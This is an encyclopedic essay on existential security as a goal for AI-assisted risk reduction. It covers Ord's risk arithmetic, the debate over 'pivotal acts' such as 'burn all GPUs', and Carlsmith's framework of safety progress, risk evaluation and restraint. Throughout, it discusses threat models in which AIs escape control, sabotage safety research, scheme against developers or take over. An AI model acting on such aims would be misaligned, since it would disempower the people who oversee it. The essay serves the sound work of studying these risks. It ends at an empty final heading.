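# Existential security as a goal for AI-assisted risk reduction

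## What existential security means

Existential security is a state in which the risk of losing humanity's long-term future is low and stays low. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, set out the idea in *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on threats to humanity's survival, and made reaching that state the first task of a strategy for humanity. From 2023 on, people working on the dangers of artificial intelligence applied the idea to the question of what AI labor should be used for. AI systems can do more and more of the work that only people used to do, including scientific research, and some writers propose using that labor to reach existential security. Most of these writers also regard AI as the largest danger on the way there.

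### Low, and staying low

Ord defines an existential risk as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction is the obvious case. He also counts an unrecoverable collapse of civilization and an inescapable dystopia, because people would survive but permanently lose the better futures once open to them. A plague that killed half the world's people would not qualify if the survivors' descendants could rebuild.

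Reaching what Ord calls "a place of safety" involves two jobs, preserving humanity's potential and protecting it. Michael Aird (2020) collected the relevant passages of Ord's book in *What is existential security?* and tried to work out what they commit Ord to. Preserving means escaping immediate danger through direct work on the most pressing risks and quick changes to norms and institutions. Protecting means setting up lasting safeguards so that civilization is ready for later dangers. Ord compares preserving to fighting the latest fire, and protecting to making changes so that fire is no longer a serious threat. Aird notes, fairly, that the two verbs are not intuitive names for these jobs. A government that stops a reckless AI project helps preserve humanity's potential, and it helps protect that potential if it also leaves behind an institution that can spot and stop the next such project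 fifty years later.

Existential security doesn't require foreseeing every future risk. Ord thinks it is enough to put humanity on a course where people take new risks seriously from the start and either manage or avoid them. He also thinks the two jobs can be done at the same time.

Short definitions of existential security are a little misleading about how low the risk must be. Ord at one point sums up the goal as "Avoid failing immediately & make it impossible to fail", and *Existential security*, an entry in the wiki of the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good), describes it as "a stable state of negligible existential risk". Aird objects that "impossible" overstates it, and Ord's own longer discussion supports this objection, because Ord calls zero risk an impossible target and warns that chasing it could backfire. Aird's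 wording is the most useful because it makes clear which risk must be low. He takes existential security to be a state in which the *total* existential risk, added up across all future time, is low.

Ord's strategy has three phases, and the first is existential security. The second is the "long reflection", in which people who are no longer in danger work out what a good future would consist of before they do anything irreversible about it. The third is achieving humanity's potential. This order lets people agree on safety while they still disagree about nearly everything else. It also means that existential security guarantees very little about how good the future will be. Aird points out that a secure humanity could still fall well short of the best future open to it.

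### The arithmetic of lasting safety

Write r₁ for the chance of an existential catastrophe in the first period, r₂ for the chance in the second period if none has happened before, and so on. The chance of getting through n periods is then the product

(1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ).

If the risk of existential catastrophe is the same r in every period, the chance of avoiding one for n periods is (1 − r)ⁿ, which shrinks toward zero as n grows, however small r is.

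Ord measures existential risk by the century. If the risk were cut to 1% a century, or roughly one in 10,000 a year, and held there, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. *Homo sapiens* has already existed for about 2,000. Under a constant risk, the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe falls toward zero as the centuries pass. If the risk instead fell by a tenth every century, from 1% to 0.9%, then 0.81% and so on, the chance of never suffering one would level off at about 90.5%.

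This is because the total risk can never exceed the sum of the separate risks, and 1% + 0.9% + 0.81% + … adds up to 10%. (The true total is slightly smaller, about 9.5%, because humanity can lose its future only once.) Ord describes a "risk budget" for the whole future, which each generation uses up part of and none can replenish. In his example, about two thirds of the 10% falls in the first ten centuries.

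The example starts from a risk of 1%, but Ord thinks the actual risk is much higher. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he put the risk for this century at about one in six. The starting level makes a great difference to the chances of survival, which are as follows for 1% and one in six.

| Centuries ahead | 1%, constant | 1%, falling by a tenth each century | One in six, constant | One in six, falling by a tenth each century |
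|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 93.7% | 16.2% | 31.5% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.5% | about 1 in 80 million | 17.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90.5% | practically nil | 17.4% |
| For ever | 0 | 90.5% | 0 | 17.4% |

A gradual decline in risk is worth little unless a steep drop comes first. Ord describes the same order, in which humanity brings this century's risk down to a very low level and then keeps reducing it.

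Ord calls the present era "the Precipice", which gives his book its title. It began when nuclear weapons first gave humanity the power to destroy itself. He argues that an era with risk as high as in the one-in-six column cannot last more than a handful of centuries, because people will either bring the risk down or suffer an existential catastrophe. He concedes that someone who puts the risk at only 1% a century could expect the era to last much longer.

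Ord uses the same arithmetic to estimate natural risks, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, from how long humanity has survived. If these had posed a 1% risk every century, the chance of lasting 2,000 centuries would have been about two in a billion. Humanity has lasted that long, so the natural risk must be far lower, and Ord puts the total at about one in 10,000 per century. Nearly all of the one in six therefore comes from things people do or make. He gives engineered pandemics one in 30 and AI one in ten, the largest share. For AI, he estimates about an even chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a one-in-five chance that, if they do, they lose control of their future.

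The risk also has to fall fast enough. If it were 1% in the first century, then a half of 1% in the next, then a third, then a quarter, and so on, the sum of the risks would grow without limit and the chance of surviving forever would be zero. In practice this hardly matters, because the chance of having survived would take something like 10³⁰ centuries to drop to one half, long after the stars have gone out.

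Aird amends Ord's account for finite futures. If some outside limit will end humanity's future anyway, existential risk need not keep falling, provided it is extremely low to begin with. For example, if the last stars die a trillion years from now and humanity holds the risk at one in 100 trillion a year until then, the total risk is about 1%. Aird guesses that Ord left this case out for brevity, because nobody knows when such a limit would arrive, or because it is hard to imagine getting risk that low. The last seems the best reason. One in 100 trillion a year is one in a trillion per century, a hundred million times lower than Ord's estimate for natural risks alone. Staying at that level would require near-perfect defenses against asteroids and supervolcanoes as well as human folly.

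If the dangers of each century had nothing to do with those of the next, people would have to try harder and harder to keep existential risk falling. Ord argues that a steady effort could be enough, because a better understanding of existential risk, or an institution that manages it well, helps in every later century too. He adds that the stock of new man-made dangers may be limited, since technology may at some point reach a ceiling. The argument about institutions seems the stronger of these, though it assumes that institutions last. Ord himself told Wiblin and his colleagues that he saw no particular signs of humanity running out of new risks to discover.

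### Risk factors and security factors

Most lists of existential risks go cause by cause: asteroids, pandemics, AI. Ord wanted a way to ask about things that affect many risks at once, and he borrowed one from global health, where researchers ask how much illness would disappear if nobody smoked. The wiki entry *Existential risk factor* defines a risk factor as anything that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, and an existential security factor as anything that lowers it. Ord's main example of a risk factor is war between great powers, which might not end humanity's future by itself but would make many of the other dangers worse. He thinks it contributes more than a percentage point of existential risk over the next century, far more than all the natural risks combined.

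In *The Precipice*, Ord is cautious about what reduces existential risk, writing that things such as "education, peace or prosperity may help protect us". The "may" matters, especially for prosperity. He lists global economic stagnation among the stressors that raise risk, but growth also brings dangerous technologies closer, and whether more growth makes the world safer on balance is an open question. Ord does allow that some variables raise risk over part of their range and lower it over another.

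*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes how AI systems of that time could add to existential risk through their effects on the balance of power and on information security. It also acknowledges that AI could be a significant help in dealing with existential risks.

In writing on AI strategy, "security factor" has since acquired a second, narrower meaning. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, uses it for three things: progress in making AI safe, the ability to evaluate its risks, and the ability to hold back its development when safety requires it. Carlsmith, a philosopher who later joined the AI company Anthropic, uses the term the same way in a later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. His factors mainly concern the loss of human control over AI, whereas Ord's can bear on any existential risk.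 The two meanings overlap less than the shared name suggests, because education, peace and prosperity would mostly fall under what Carlsmith calls "backdrop capacity", the general health of a civilization, which he keeps separate from his three factors. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), he doubts that people working on safety should focus on backdrop capacity, because its effect on the risk of losing control is so diffuse.

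### How the idea reached AI strategy

The phrase is slightly older than Ord's book. William MacAskill, who co-founded the effective altruism movement with Ord, used it in a 2018 podcast interview for humanity's position once it had cut the risk of extinction to practically zero. That was the only really relevant use Aird found when he searched for the phrase in February 2020. Soon after *The Precipice* came out, Nathan Sears used the phrase differently in security studies, as the name of a framework for security policy that puts the survival of humanity at its center. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) examine the relation between security and existential risk, and complain that most people who study such risks simply assume that security is attainable and good.

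The idea that AI might do some of the protecting also goes back to 2020, when *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* briefly discussed "existential safety systems", which consist of people, automated tools or both and exist mainly to protect the public from dangers on this scale. AI could help them by processing large amounts of data, running simulations and making judgments that would be impractical for people to make one by one. The discussion includes a warning that whoever runs such a system might abuse its power.

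In 2023 the phrase "existential security" began to be linked with work on AI. That January Amy Labenz announced a Summit on Existential Security on the Effective Altruism Forum. In May the research organization Rethink Priorities (2023) published the strategy of its General Longtermism team, which had just renamed itself the Existential Security team to reflect its focus on reducing existential risk. This use is looser than Ord's, since one can reduce a risk without getting close to a state in which it stays low. By June the team had decided that all the new projects it helped to launch that year would concern AI, since most of the promising ideas it had found were about AI and some had started to look more feasible. The same year Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "d/acc", a program to speed up defensive technologies ahead of harmful ones.

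The proposals of 2024 went by other names. In January, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit long worried about AI, publicly opposed trying to align AI at humanity's present level of ability. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first, and Carlsmith understands their plan to begin with a global pause on AI development. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) returned to Ord's phrase in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, published on 14 March 2025. They used it in the title and two headings without defining it, and thanked both Ord and Carlsmith for comments or conversations. They propose speeding up the particular AI applications that would help people handle existential risks.

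Carlsmith published *AI for AI safety* the same month. He doesn't use the phrase "existential security", and he prefers many small improvements to the "pivotal act" of earlier plans, a single action that would end the danger from AI or drastically improve the odds. His goal is also much more limited than Ord's. He notes in the earlier essay that he is planning only for safe access to the benefits of some minimal form of superintelligence, not for a good future in general. In Ord's terms, achieving this would mostly preserve humanity's potential and leave nearly all the work of protecting it still to be done.

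## One decisive act, or the same outcome through many actors

Carlsmith prefers many small improvements to the pivotal act, which is the older proposal for what to do with powerful AI. Defenders of the pivotal act start with the reasonable question of what would have to happen for the danger from AI to end. Their answer is a useful standard for judging later plans, even though the proposal is easy to caricature as a plan for one laboratory to take over the world.

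### A deliberately narrow term

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described the idea of a pivotal act in 2015 for Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. *Pivotal act* defines the term as an action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later", a standard that almost no human actions meet. By late 2021, researchers used the term for events that either secure a good outcome or make one drastically more likely.

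The definition is narrow on purpose. Suppose a funder who worries that AI will wipe out humanity offers grants for "AI safety". Researchers will be tempted to write papers they know they can finish, say on self-driving trucks and unemployment, and to defend them by arguing that unemployment might slow growth, slower growth might make countries more hostile, and hostility might make an AI arms race harder to avoid. Even if every step is right, the paper would be one small input among thousands, and the funder wanted something that changes the outcome.

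The entry applies the same test to more impressive feats. An AI confined so tightly that it can only output checkable proofs of theorems chosen in advance would advance mathematics, which is useful for alignment research (getting AI to pursue what its developers intend), but the world would still be in as much danger as before. Curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis also fail the test.

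Uploading researchers is one example that does count. An AI scans the brains of fifty people and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed, so that each lives through about 27 years in a day. They might still fail to solve alignment, but they would be the only such researchers anywhere, and they would have decades or centuries for work that everyone else has to rush. The other examples are an AI that prevents all hostile superintelligences from arising, and human enhancement that produces people significantly smarter than anyone alive today. A world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies is a borderline case.

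Arbital illustrates the distinction with a deck of cards. A few cards are aces, which represent superintelligences, and dealing continues until an ace turns up, red for a good outcome or black for a catastrophe. A joker that kept any ace from ever turning up would matter enormously. A card that changed the mix of aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal, and the uploaded researchers are meant to be such a card. A card that slowed the deal by 1% would not be pivotal, and even one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be "highly desirable, but not pivotal".

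The argument about speed is right as long as nobody uses the extra time to change the deck. The argument about 51% is weaker, because people could play many such cards. If each added one percentage point, forty of them would raise the chance from 50% to 90%. Carlsmith calls something like this a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts". Still, anyone who proposes forty small cards should explain what they would achieve together.

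People soon began using "pivotal act" more loosely than its definition allowed. Raemon (2022), in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, reported that the term spread rapidly after MIRI published a series of conversations in 2021, starting with one between Ngo and Yudkowsky, and that most people picked it up from context. Some were using it for anything that delays artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities) by a few years or decades.

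### MIRI's reasoning from the end backward

In December 2017 MIRI explained where such an act would fit into a larger strategy. The explanation sat at the bottom of an appeal for donations, which may be one reason people misread it. MIRI (2017) started from a good outcome, asked how it would most likely come about, and repeated the question until it arrived at something people could do at the time. In condensed form:

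1. Humanity works out what the best long-run future is and brings it about. Very little can be said about that future with confidence, and anyone who rushes to lock in one picture of it will probably make catastrophic mistakes.
2. So humanity first needs a stable period, in which people improve their judgment and perhaps solve alignment for fully autonomous AI.
3. Before that, the acute risk period has to end. This is the time during which some actor could build AI that causes a catastrophe and nothing reliably prevents it.
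4. Ending it takes a technology that reduces the risk.
5. The likeliest way to get such a technology soon enough is to have AGI carry out a small set of concrete science and engineering tasks.
6. That requires a "minimal aligned AGI", with just enough capability for those tasks.
7. To build one, a project needs a technological lead, good security and trustworthy leadership. Its developers also need to understand how their system solves each problem it works on.
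8. Few kinds of AI allow that much understanding, so leading researchers have to steer toward them early.

The first three steps closely follow Ord's order, with the stable period in place of his long reflection, and they are the best-argued part. If AGI could well destroy humanity within decades, people will make irreversible decisions in a hurry, and that seems unlikely to go well. Steps 4 and 5 are forecasts about technology and politics. MIRI expected AGI to arrive before any other technology that could end the acute risk period, and the list has no step at which governments agree to stop. A footnote allows for other paths, which MIRI considered less likely but still worth some of the world's effort. MIRI now calls for an international halt.

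Bensinger, in *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, corrected several misreadings on MIRI's behalf. The list described what MIRI would be least surprised to see in a world where things went well, not MIRI's organizational plan, as some readers had thought. MIRI was working only on the last step and was not trying to build AGI. In "minimal aligned AGI", "minimal" refers to what the system can do, but others had read the phrase as "minimally aligned AGI", as if developers should do the least alignment work they could get away with. MIRI wanted developers to over-engineer the system for safety *and* limit its capabilities, because every further capability is one more thing to align and one more point of failure. A good plan should work, or at least fail safely, if the system turns out much smarter than intended.

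The conditions in step 7 are strict, and a laboratory does not meet them just by being ahead. Bensinger explained in the discussion of his post that "trustworthy command" included having leaders who fully grasp the danger and would not object if the technical staff had to delete the code or abort the project. MIRI did not believe that any project in 2017 met all the conditions.

### Why a weak AI would not be enough

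Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, made the case in a much bleaker form, as part of a long list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. He begins by arguing that time is limited, because the chips used for AI (GPUs) are everywhere and knowledge of algorithms keeps spreading. Two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, he expects five others to be able to. If all the powerful actors held back, they would only delay this, since weaker ones would catch up as hardware and software improved. Only stopping all hardware and software progress worldwide would remove the time limit. In the comments on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026), a defender of this point still held that someone in a small country with enough chips would eventually manage it, while granting that a treaty "would drastically help".

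If Yudkowsky is right about the time limit, one safe AI does little good by itself. Suppose, for illustration, that six developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The chance that humanity avoids catastrophe is then 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Making one developer's AI perfectly safe raises this only to 0.9⁵, or about 59%, because the other five are still as dangerous as before.

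Yudkowsky concludes that whoever has AGI first must use it to stop everyone else. His usual example is "burn all GPUs", using tiny machines that hunt down the world's chips. He doesn't advocate this, and thinks it would be needlessly hard to align an AI for it. He offers it as a slight overestimate of the power the real act would need. He doesn't name the real act because he considers all the known candidates too far outside acceptable opinion.

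Yudkowsky argues that there is no "pivotal weak act", the gentler version people had long hoped for, which an AI could perform while still too weak to be dangerous. In his view, people cannot stop all AI developers now, because many of them don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as anyone who might try. To break that deadlock, an AI would have to do things that people could not work out for themselves, and a system that can do this is no longer safe just because it is weak. Developers also could not train it on the real task by trial and error. An AI can practice a task millions of times only if failures do little harm, which is not true of an act such as burning all GPUs.

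He compares a running AGI of this sort to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its operators actively maintain the properties that keep it safe. He sets a low standard for success and would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

This argument is strong against proposals to save the world with a slightly better chatbot, but weaker on the deadlock itself. People struggle to halt AI development partly because the other side is just as capable, and a weak AI can't change that. But the other side also doesn't believe in the danger, and evidence can persuade them. The argument also depends on attack being easier than defense. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* considers the scenario in which an AI uses nanotechnology to kill everyone, and points out that it would no longer call for a pivotal act if nanotechnology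 could just as easily provide reliable defenses.

### What the intention does to a laboratory

Less than two months earlier, Andrew Critch, a co-author of the 2020 ARCHES report, had criticized one kind of pivotal act, in which an AGI developer forcibly shuts down every other AGI project. The developer might use hacking, physical sabotage, mass media campaigns or threats. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Critch (2022) wrote that he had heard dozens of people argue for this, and that at least a dozen of them had not been joking.

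He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world allows other projects to continue after one group succeeds safely, one of them will probably cause it. But he denies that the successful group therefore has to destroy everyone else's hardware. He argues that well before AGI, a company will probably develop other capabilities that surprise people. It can show these to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible or harmless, and those outsiders can then help regulate the technology.

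He also argues that the plan does damage long before anyone carries it out. A laboratory that intends to shut down its rivals by force has to hire people who can accept being hostile toward the rest of the world, and such people make poor partners for other institutions. As the staff grows and changes, they begin to suspect one another of wavering. If they get a powerful system, they will feel pressure to use it before someone stops them. Employees also leave and talk, so rivals learn of the plan, fear for their property and physical safety, and take more risks to build such a system first.

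Critch thinks humanity should develop tools to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as an electromagnetic pulse that can disable an AI that has escaped onto the internet. But he objects to AGI developers being the ones who plan to build such tools.

A commenter on the post replied that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan", and argued that people who favor a pivotal act by one laboratory have usually thought of the United Nations but see no way of getting it to care. This is a fair answer to Critch's charge of fallacy, since they are making a pessimistic judgment about politics and he may simply be more hopeful. His argument about hiring and fear holds even if the pessimists are right about politics. Another commenter described the disagreement as a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone with unlimited ability of one kind would need none of the other, but any realistic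 plan will need some of each.

### Does any single act have to be pivotal?

Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI on human feedback, replied to *AGI Ruin* with his own list, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that powerful AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, and that a policy of not building it would require a kind of international coordination that has often failed in easier cases.

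Christiano calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act "misguided". He argues that aligned AI systems can advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise grow on, presumably things like easy profits and badly protected computers. None of this has to be decisive to reduce the risk greatly. He thinks the search for a single decisive act gives people an unrealistic picture of the future and of what AI companies should do.

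Christiano's objection about power is the more damaging one. A laboratory that could force the whole world to give up its most powerful computers could force it to do anything else, and governments would correctly see such a laboratory as a threat to their existence. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be to prepare such a takeover in secret and how strongly states would respond. Preferring this route to ordinary policy work would require extreme confidence about how governments behave. He admits that the required policy change would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he gives it a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gives survival.

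Christiano says he states his disagreements mostly without argument, and on the main point he doesn't show that his methods would end the acute risk period. A large reduction in risk doesn't necessarily end it. Halving an annual risk of 10% roughly triples the chance of surviving twenty years, from 12% to 36%, but the chance of survival keeps falling each year after that. His methods could still end the period if they led to a solution that everyone adopts, or to evidence strong enough to bring about an effective ban.

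### The immune system

Critch's second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), came out twelve days after *AGI Ruin* and quotes its passage on weak acts. Critch agrees that any single act strong enough to stop all other developers is unsafe, and concludes that no single actor should attempt one. He argues that humanity should still aim for the same outcome, but through a "pivotal process" made up of many acts by many people and institutions.

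Critch's example is an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes far more secure, and a network of non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse emitters physically shuts down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if several states and companies separately designed, built and installed the emitters in various jurisdictions. Critch expects the process to be safer because it changes the world piece by piece, and easier because nobody alarms others by planning to transform everything alone. He doesn't predict that humanity will succeed, and he asks readers to assume the immune system would be enough, since his subject is how to bring it about.

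Yudkowsky replied in the first comment, asking what "way more secure" meant and whether Critch could describe the global dictatorship that would run the emitters and monitor every computer. He also asked what violence it would use against countries that refused monitoring, and whether it would kill political leaders who opposed the plan. Yudkowsky had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such acts are, and he thought Critch's version sounded milder only because it was vaguer.

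One later commenter asked whether the system, if it were based in the United States, would fire into China or Russia when the suspected AI was there, and how often it would do so by mistake. Another pointed out that software able to recognize a rogue AI would have to be complicated, and that complicated software can be hacked, possibly by the AI it is looking for.

One commenter on Critch's post objected to the word "safer" because it can mean less likely to *cause* a bad outcome or less likely to be *followed* by one. For example, when American regulators blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the harm that bad tests could do, but the lack of testing did far more harm. A laboratory that renounces pivotal acts is less likely to cause a bad outcome itself, but whether one becomes less likely overall depends on what everyone else does. The commenter also proposed a milder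 pivotal act, which is to use AGI to run thousands of fast copies of the best human thinkers. These copies could monitor AGI projects everywhere and intervene locally, without destroying property on a mass scale. The commenter welcomed pivotal processes but did not want people to avoid the subject of pivotal acts, in case one proved necessary.

Yudkowsky is right that spreading an act among many actors doesn't remove the coercion. A country that refuses to have its computers monitored faces the same demand from forty governments as from one laboratory. But the amount of coercion can differ greatly. Governments already inspect factories and confiscate equipment at home under their own laws, and if most of them do the same with AI, force across borders is needed only against the holdouts. So Yudkowsky has shown that Critch's process leaves the hardest part unfinished, but not that it is as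 dangerous as the single act. His complaint about vagueness also applies to his own position, because "burn all GPUs" stands in for an act he has not named.

Critch argues convincingly that a private plan to disable all rivals makes the race more dangerous, and he is right to separate the outcome from the number of actors who bring it about. That separation was already implicit in Arbital's borderline case, a world government that monitors dangerous technology. But he has not shown that many actors can reach the outcome in time. The pivotal act view is much better supported as an account of where humanity has to end up than of who must act. Its claim about who must act relies on a pessimism about governments that neither Yudkowsky nor MIRI argues for in any detail.

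Some critics reject the framing altogether. One, commenting on Raemon's post, compared AI to a nuclear power plant, where a team of heroes can sometimes prevent a meltdown but most of the safety comes from many layers of protection that keep a failure from spreading. An opponent replied that general wisdom about complex systems doesn't settle whether AGI is an exception. In another comment, someone accepted that people might do without the concept but insisted that humanity has to leave the acute risk period somehow, and that many plans that sound helpful don't achieve this even when combined. This seems right, and it suggests keeping the end of the acute risk period as the goal while leaving open how many acts it takes.

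### Three tests for the endpoint

To pass the first test, a plan must stop every dangerous project. That includes projects by small developers and by developers that don't exist yet, because building a given AI gets easier with time. Yudkowsky warns that if Facebook's AI laboratory stops, some open-source group may destroy the world a year later. An agreement between the two leading countries fails the test if a third country can build the same AI. A comment on *Launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on earth* describes the goal as a world where random people can't suddenly kill everyone, whether with AGI or bioweapons.

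In principle, a plan could achieve existential security without shutting anyone down, if defenses were so good that a rogue AI could do no lasting harm. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, doubts that, in many scenarios, good AGIs could provide such defenses. Attackers may have the advantage, and people may not trust even a good AGI with the powers it would need to protect them.

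The second test is whether the result lasts long enough, which need not be forever. Arbital counts it as the *nice* case if an AI prevents hostile superintelligences only temporarily. A comment under Raemon's post explains that how long is enough depends on what people do with the time. If some second plan is certain to succeed provided that humanity survives for six years after AGI, then six years is enough. Without such a plan, the protection has to last until the remaining work is done. Another participant suggested delaying AGI by ten years and solving alignment in the meantime, which works only if alignment takes no more than ten years. Since nobody knows how long that will take, a delay that people can extend is much more valuable than one with a fixed end.

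The last test is whether people can use that time to solve the remaining problems. On MIRI's account, these include at least aligning fully autonomous AI and improving our judgment about what a good future would be. Ord would add building lasting safeguards against later dangers. If someone destroyed every computer and kept people from building new ones for fifty years, that would meet the first two tests, at least for AI, but alignment researchers would have nothing to run experiments on.

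Those who end the acute risk period could also waste the time they gain by imposing their own values. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, Soares (2022) thinks most people would rather leave room for moral growth, and that those competent enough to end the period safely are also more likely to see why they should. This is plausible, but it is a weak safeguard because it relies on the character of whoever wins. The pressure to hurry may also remain. Thomas Cederborg argues in a 2024 post, listed on LessWrong's *Pivotal Acts* page, that shutting down all competing AI projects might not gain much time, because time pressure can also be internal.

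## Spending AI labor on safety, risk evaluation and restraint

Carlsmith's plan leaves open how many acts it takes to get past the danger from AI. He asks what a civilization has to be good at to survive the arrival of superintelligence (AI that is vastly better than people at nearly every mental task), and then how AI labor could make it better at those things. He develops this in two essays. *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) presents a simple model of the problem, and *AI for AI safety* adds AI labor to the model.

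### The frontier and the safety range

Carlsmith measures AI capability on a single scale. Each developer has a *capability frontier*, the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far, and a *safety range*, which extends up to the most powerful AI it can build and deploy safely. The developer needs to keep its frontier within its safety range.

If frontier AIs escape, the result may be a "loss of control", which Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* describes as a world in which AIs that ignore or resist human instructions become the dominant actors and people are sidelined or dead. Humanity could lose its power even without a shared plan among the AIs, if many of them escaped control separately and kept competing with one another for different aims.

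Carlsmith's three security factors decide whether the frontier stays inside:

- *Safety progress* widens the range and makes it cheaper to build a given level of AI safely.
- *Risk evaluation* shows where the frontier and the edge of the range are, and where the next step of development would put them.
- *Capability restraint* holds the frontier back, or steers it toward safer kinds of AI, when the next step would go over the edge.

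Carlsmith compares the work to exploring a dark cave partly covered in slime that releases poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly (safety progress) but only a weak flashlight to find it with (risk evaluation), and they must be able to stand still until the way ahead is clear (restraint). A better lamp doesn't help if they can't see the slime or won't wait for it to melt.

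How hard the task is depends partly on facts nobody controls, such as how readily a given way of training AI produces systems that scheme against their developers. He calls these facts the "problem profile". The overall chance of avoiding disaster is the sum, over all possible problem profiles, of each profile's probability times the chance that civilization would cope with it. He wants people to raise this total wherever they can raise it most, which is different from preparing for the worst case. Someone who insists on surviving even a breakthrough that lets anybody turn an old iPhone into a hostile superintelligence may end up proposing a highly coercive world government.

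This standard is looser than that of pivotal act defenders, who want a plan to stop every dangerous project. Carlsmith still wants plans that cover hard cases. He finds it disturbingly plausible that the problem is extremely hard, and complains that many approaches to alignment amount to a plan to die if it is.

### What the AI labor would do

Carlsmith uses "AI for AI safety" to mean any strategy that relies heavily on future AI labor to deal with the alignment problem, without assuming that people must first make radical progress on alignment themselves.

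Carlsmith considers alignment research the most important use of this labor. When he wrote, AIs already graded other AIs' outputs during training, labeled neurons in neural networks, and searched transcripts for signs that a model was only pretending to be aligned. He imagined later systems taking over the whole process, from generating and criticizing ideas to running experiments and interpreting the results. In his later essay on restraint, he says this matters so much because human alignment researchers are too few and too slow.

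AI labor can also widen the safety range by making the outside world harder to attack, without changing the developer's AI. If AIs could prove mathematically that enough of the world's software is secure, a rogue AI would find it much harder to escape from a laboratory or take over other people's computers. AIs could also watch for rogue systems, block attempts to manipulate people, and help develop rapid diagnostics and vaccines for engineered diseases. Much of this overlaps with Buterin's d/acc, though Carlsmith considers only AI labor and the alignment problem.

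He is less keen on using up the "free energy" that Christiano hoped aligned AIs would consume. Ordinary AIs competing in the economy do make it harder for a rogue AI to gain outsized wealth, but he doubts that people working on safety can do the most good there. He also notes that better computer security could interfere with some proposals for keeping rival states in check, because those proposals depend on each state being able to sabotage the other's AI projects with cyberattacks.

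For risk evaluation, AIs could design and run tests for dangerous abilities. They could help write and check safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to build or deploy. They could also help create "model organisms", AIs that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehavior. Carlsmith singles out forecasting because it gives unusually concrete feedback. Once the outcome is known, researchers can score a forecast and use the score both to train the AI and to decide how far to trust it. This works well for predicting next year's test results, for example. It works much less well for the most important forecast, whether a superintelligence will stay under control, because the score may come too late to help.

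AI labor also has many possible uses in restraint. AIs could advise companies and governments on what will happen if they press ahead, find deals that both sides of a negotiation prefer, and design ways for the parties to verify each other's promises. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe several such tools. AIs could also help build monitoring devices into chips and carry out inspections without exposing private information. They could take part in enforcement, through cyberattacks on dangerous projects or, at the extreme, military force. Carlsmith calls this last use one of the scariest on his list.

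Restraint is also the area where AI labor seems least able to replace people. Carlsmith grants that it is an especially political problem that depends on the decisions of people and institutions, so large amounts of automated labor probably help less than in technical research. If countries could already agree to a global pause and lack only the will, he is unsure how much AI labor would help by itself. He thinks understanding the risks better, and being better able to find and enforce acceptable agreements, could make some difference. A commenter on *AI for AI safety* suggested training AIs to give wise advice to particular decision makers, because people can compensate for an adviser's weaknesses. That seems promising, at least where leaders resist restraint because they misunderstand the danger and not because they want to win.

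### Two feedback loops

Developers can also use the same AI labor to make AI more capable. More capable AIs then do more of the research that produces still more capable AIs, which could push the frontier out of the safety range very quickly. Carlsmith calls this the AI capabilities feedback loop and contrasts it with an AI safety feedback loop, in which people strengthen the three security factors with AIs they can already use safely. Stronger factors let people safely use more capable AIs, which strengthen the factors further.

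The safety loop can keep up with the capabilities loop if developers widen the safety range so fast that the frontier never catches up, or if they get good enough at risk evaluation and restraint to hold the frontier back whenever the range is too narrow. Most realistic plans would need some of both, but the two approaches conflict. As Carlsmith notes, a developer that relies heavily on holding the frontier back also denies its safety research the help of more capable AIs, so the safety loop stalls as well.

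Carlsmith thinks this work is urgent because of the loops. If huge numbers of fast AI researchers worked on capabilities while alignment research was still limited by the pace of human researchers, the frontier would probably leave the safety range soon unless it were held back for a long time. He therefore puts a heavy burden of proof on strategies that rely only on restraint or only on human researchers. In the introduction to his essay series, he ranks the safety, effectiveness and scale of AI labor used for safety work among the most important things people can still influence.

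Some people think this gets the order wrong. Carlsmith quotes Leahy and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that people must solve alignment before they can use AIs safely and effectively for such work, and that the strategy implicitly assumes the solution. MIRI's plan to enhance human intelligence first goes further. Carlsmith takes these worries seriously. His main concerns are that people may fail to recognize good safety work, that AIs may sabotage it, and that AIs able to do it may also be able to take over. But he doesn't think these concerns justify giving up on AI labor before anyone has made an extremely serious attempt to use it.

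### The sweet spot

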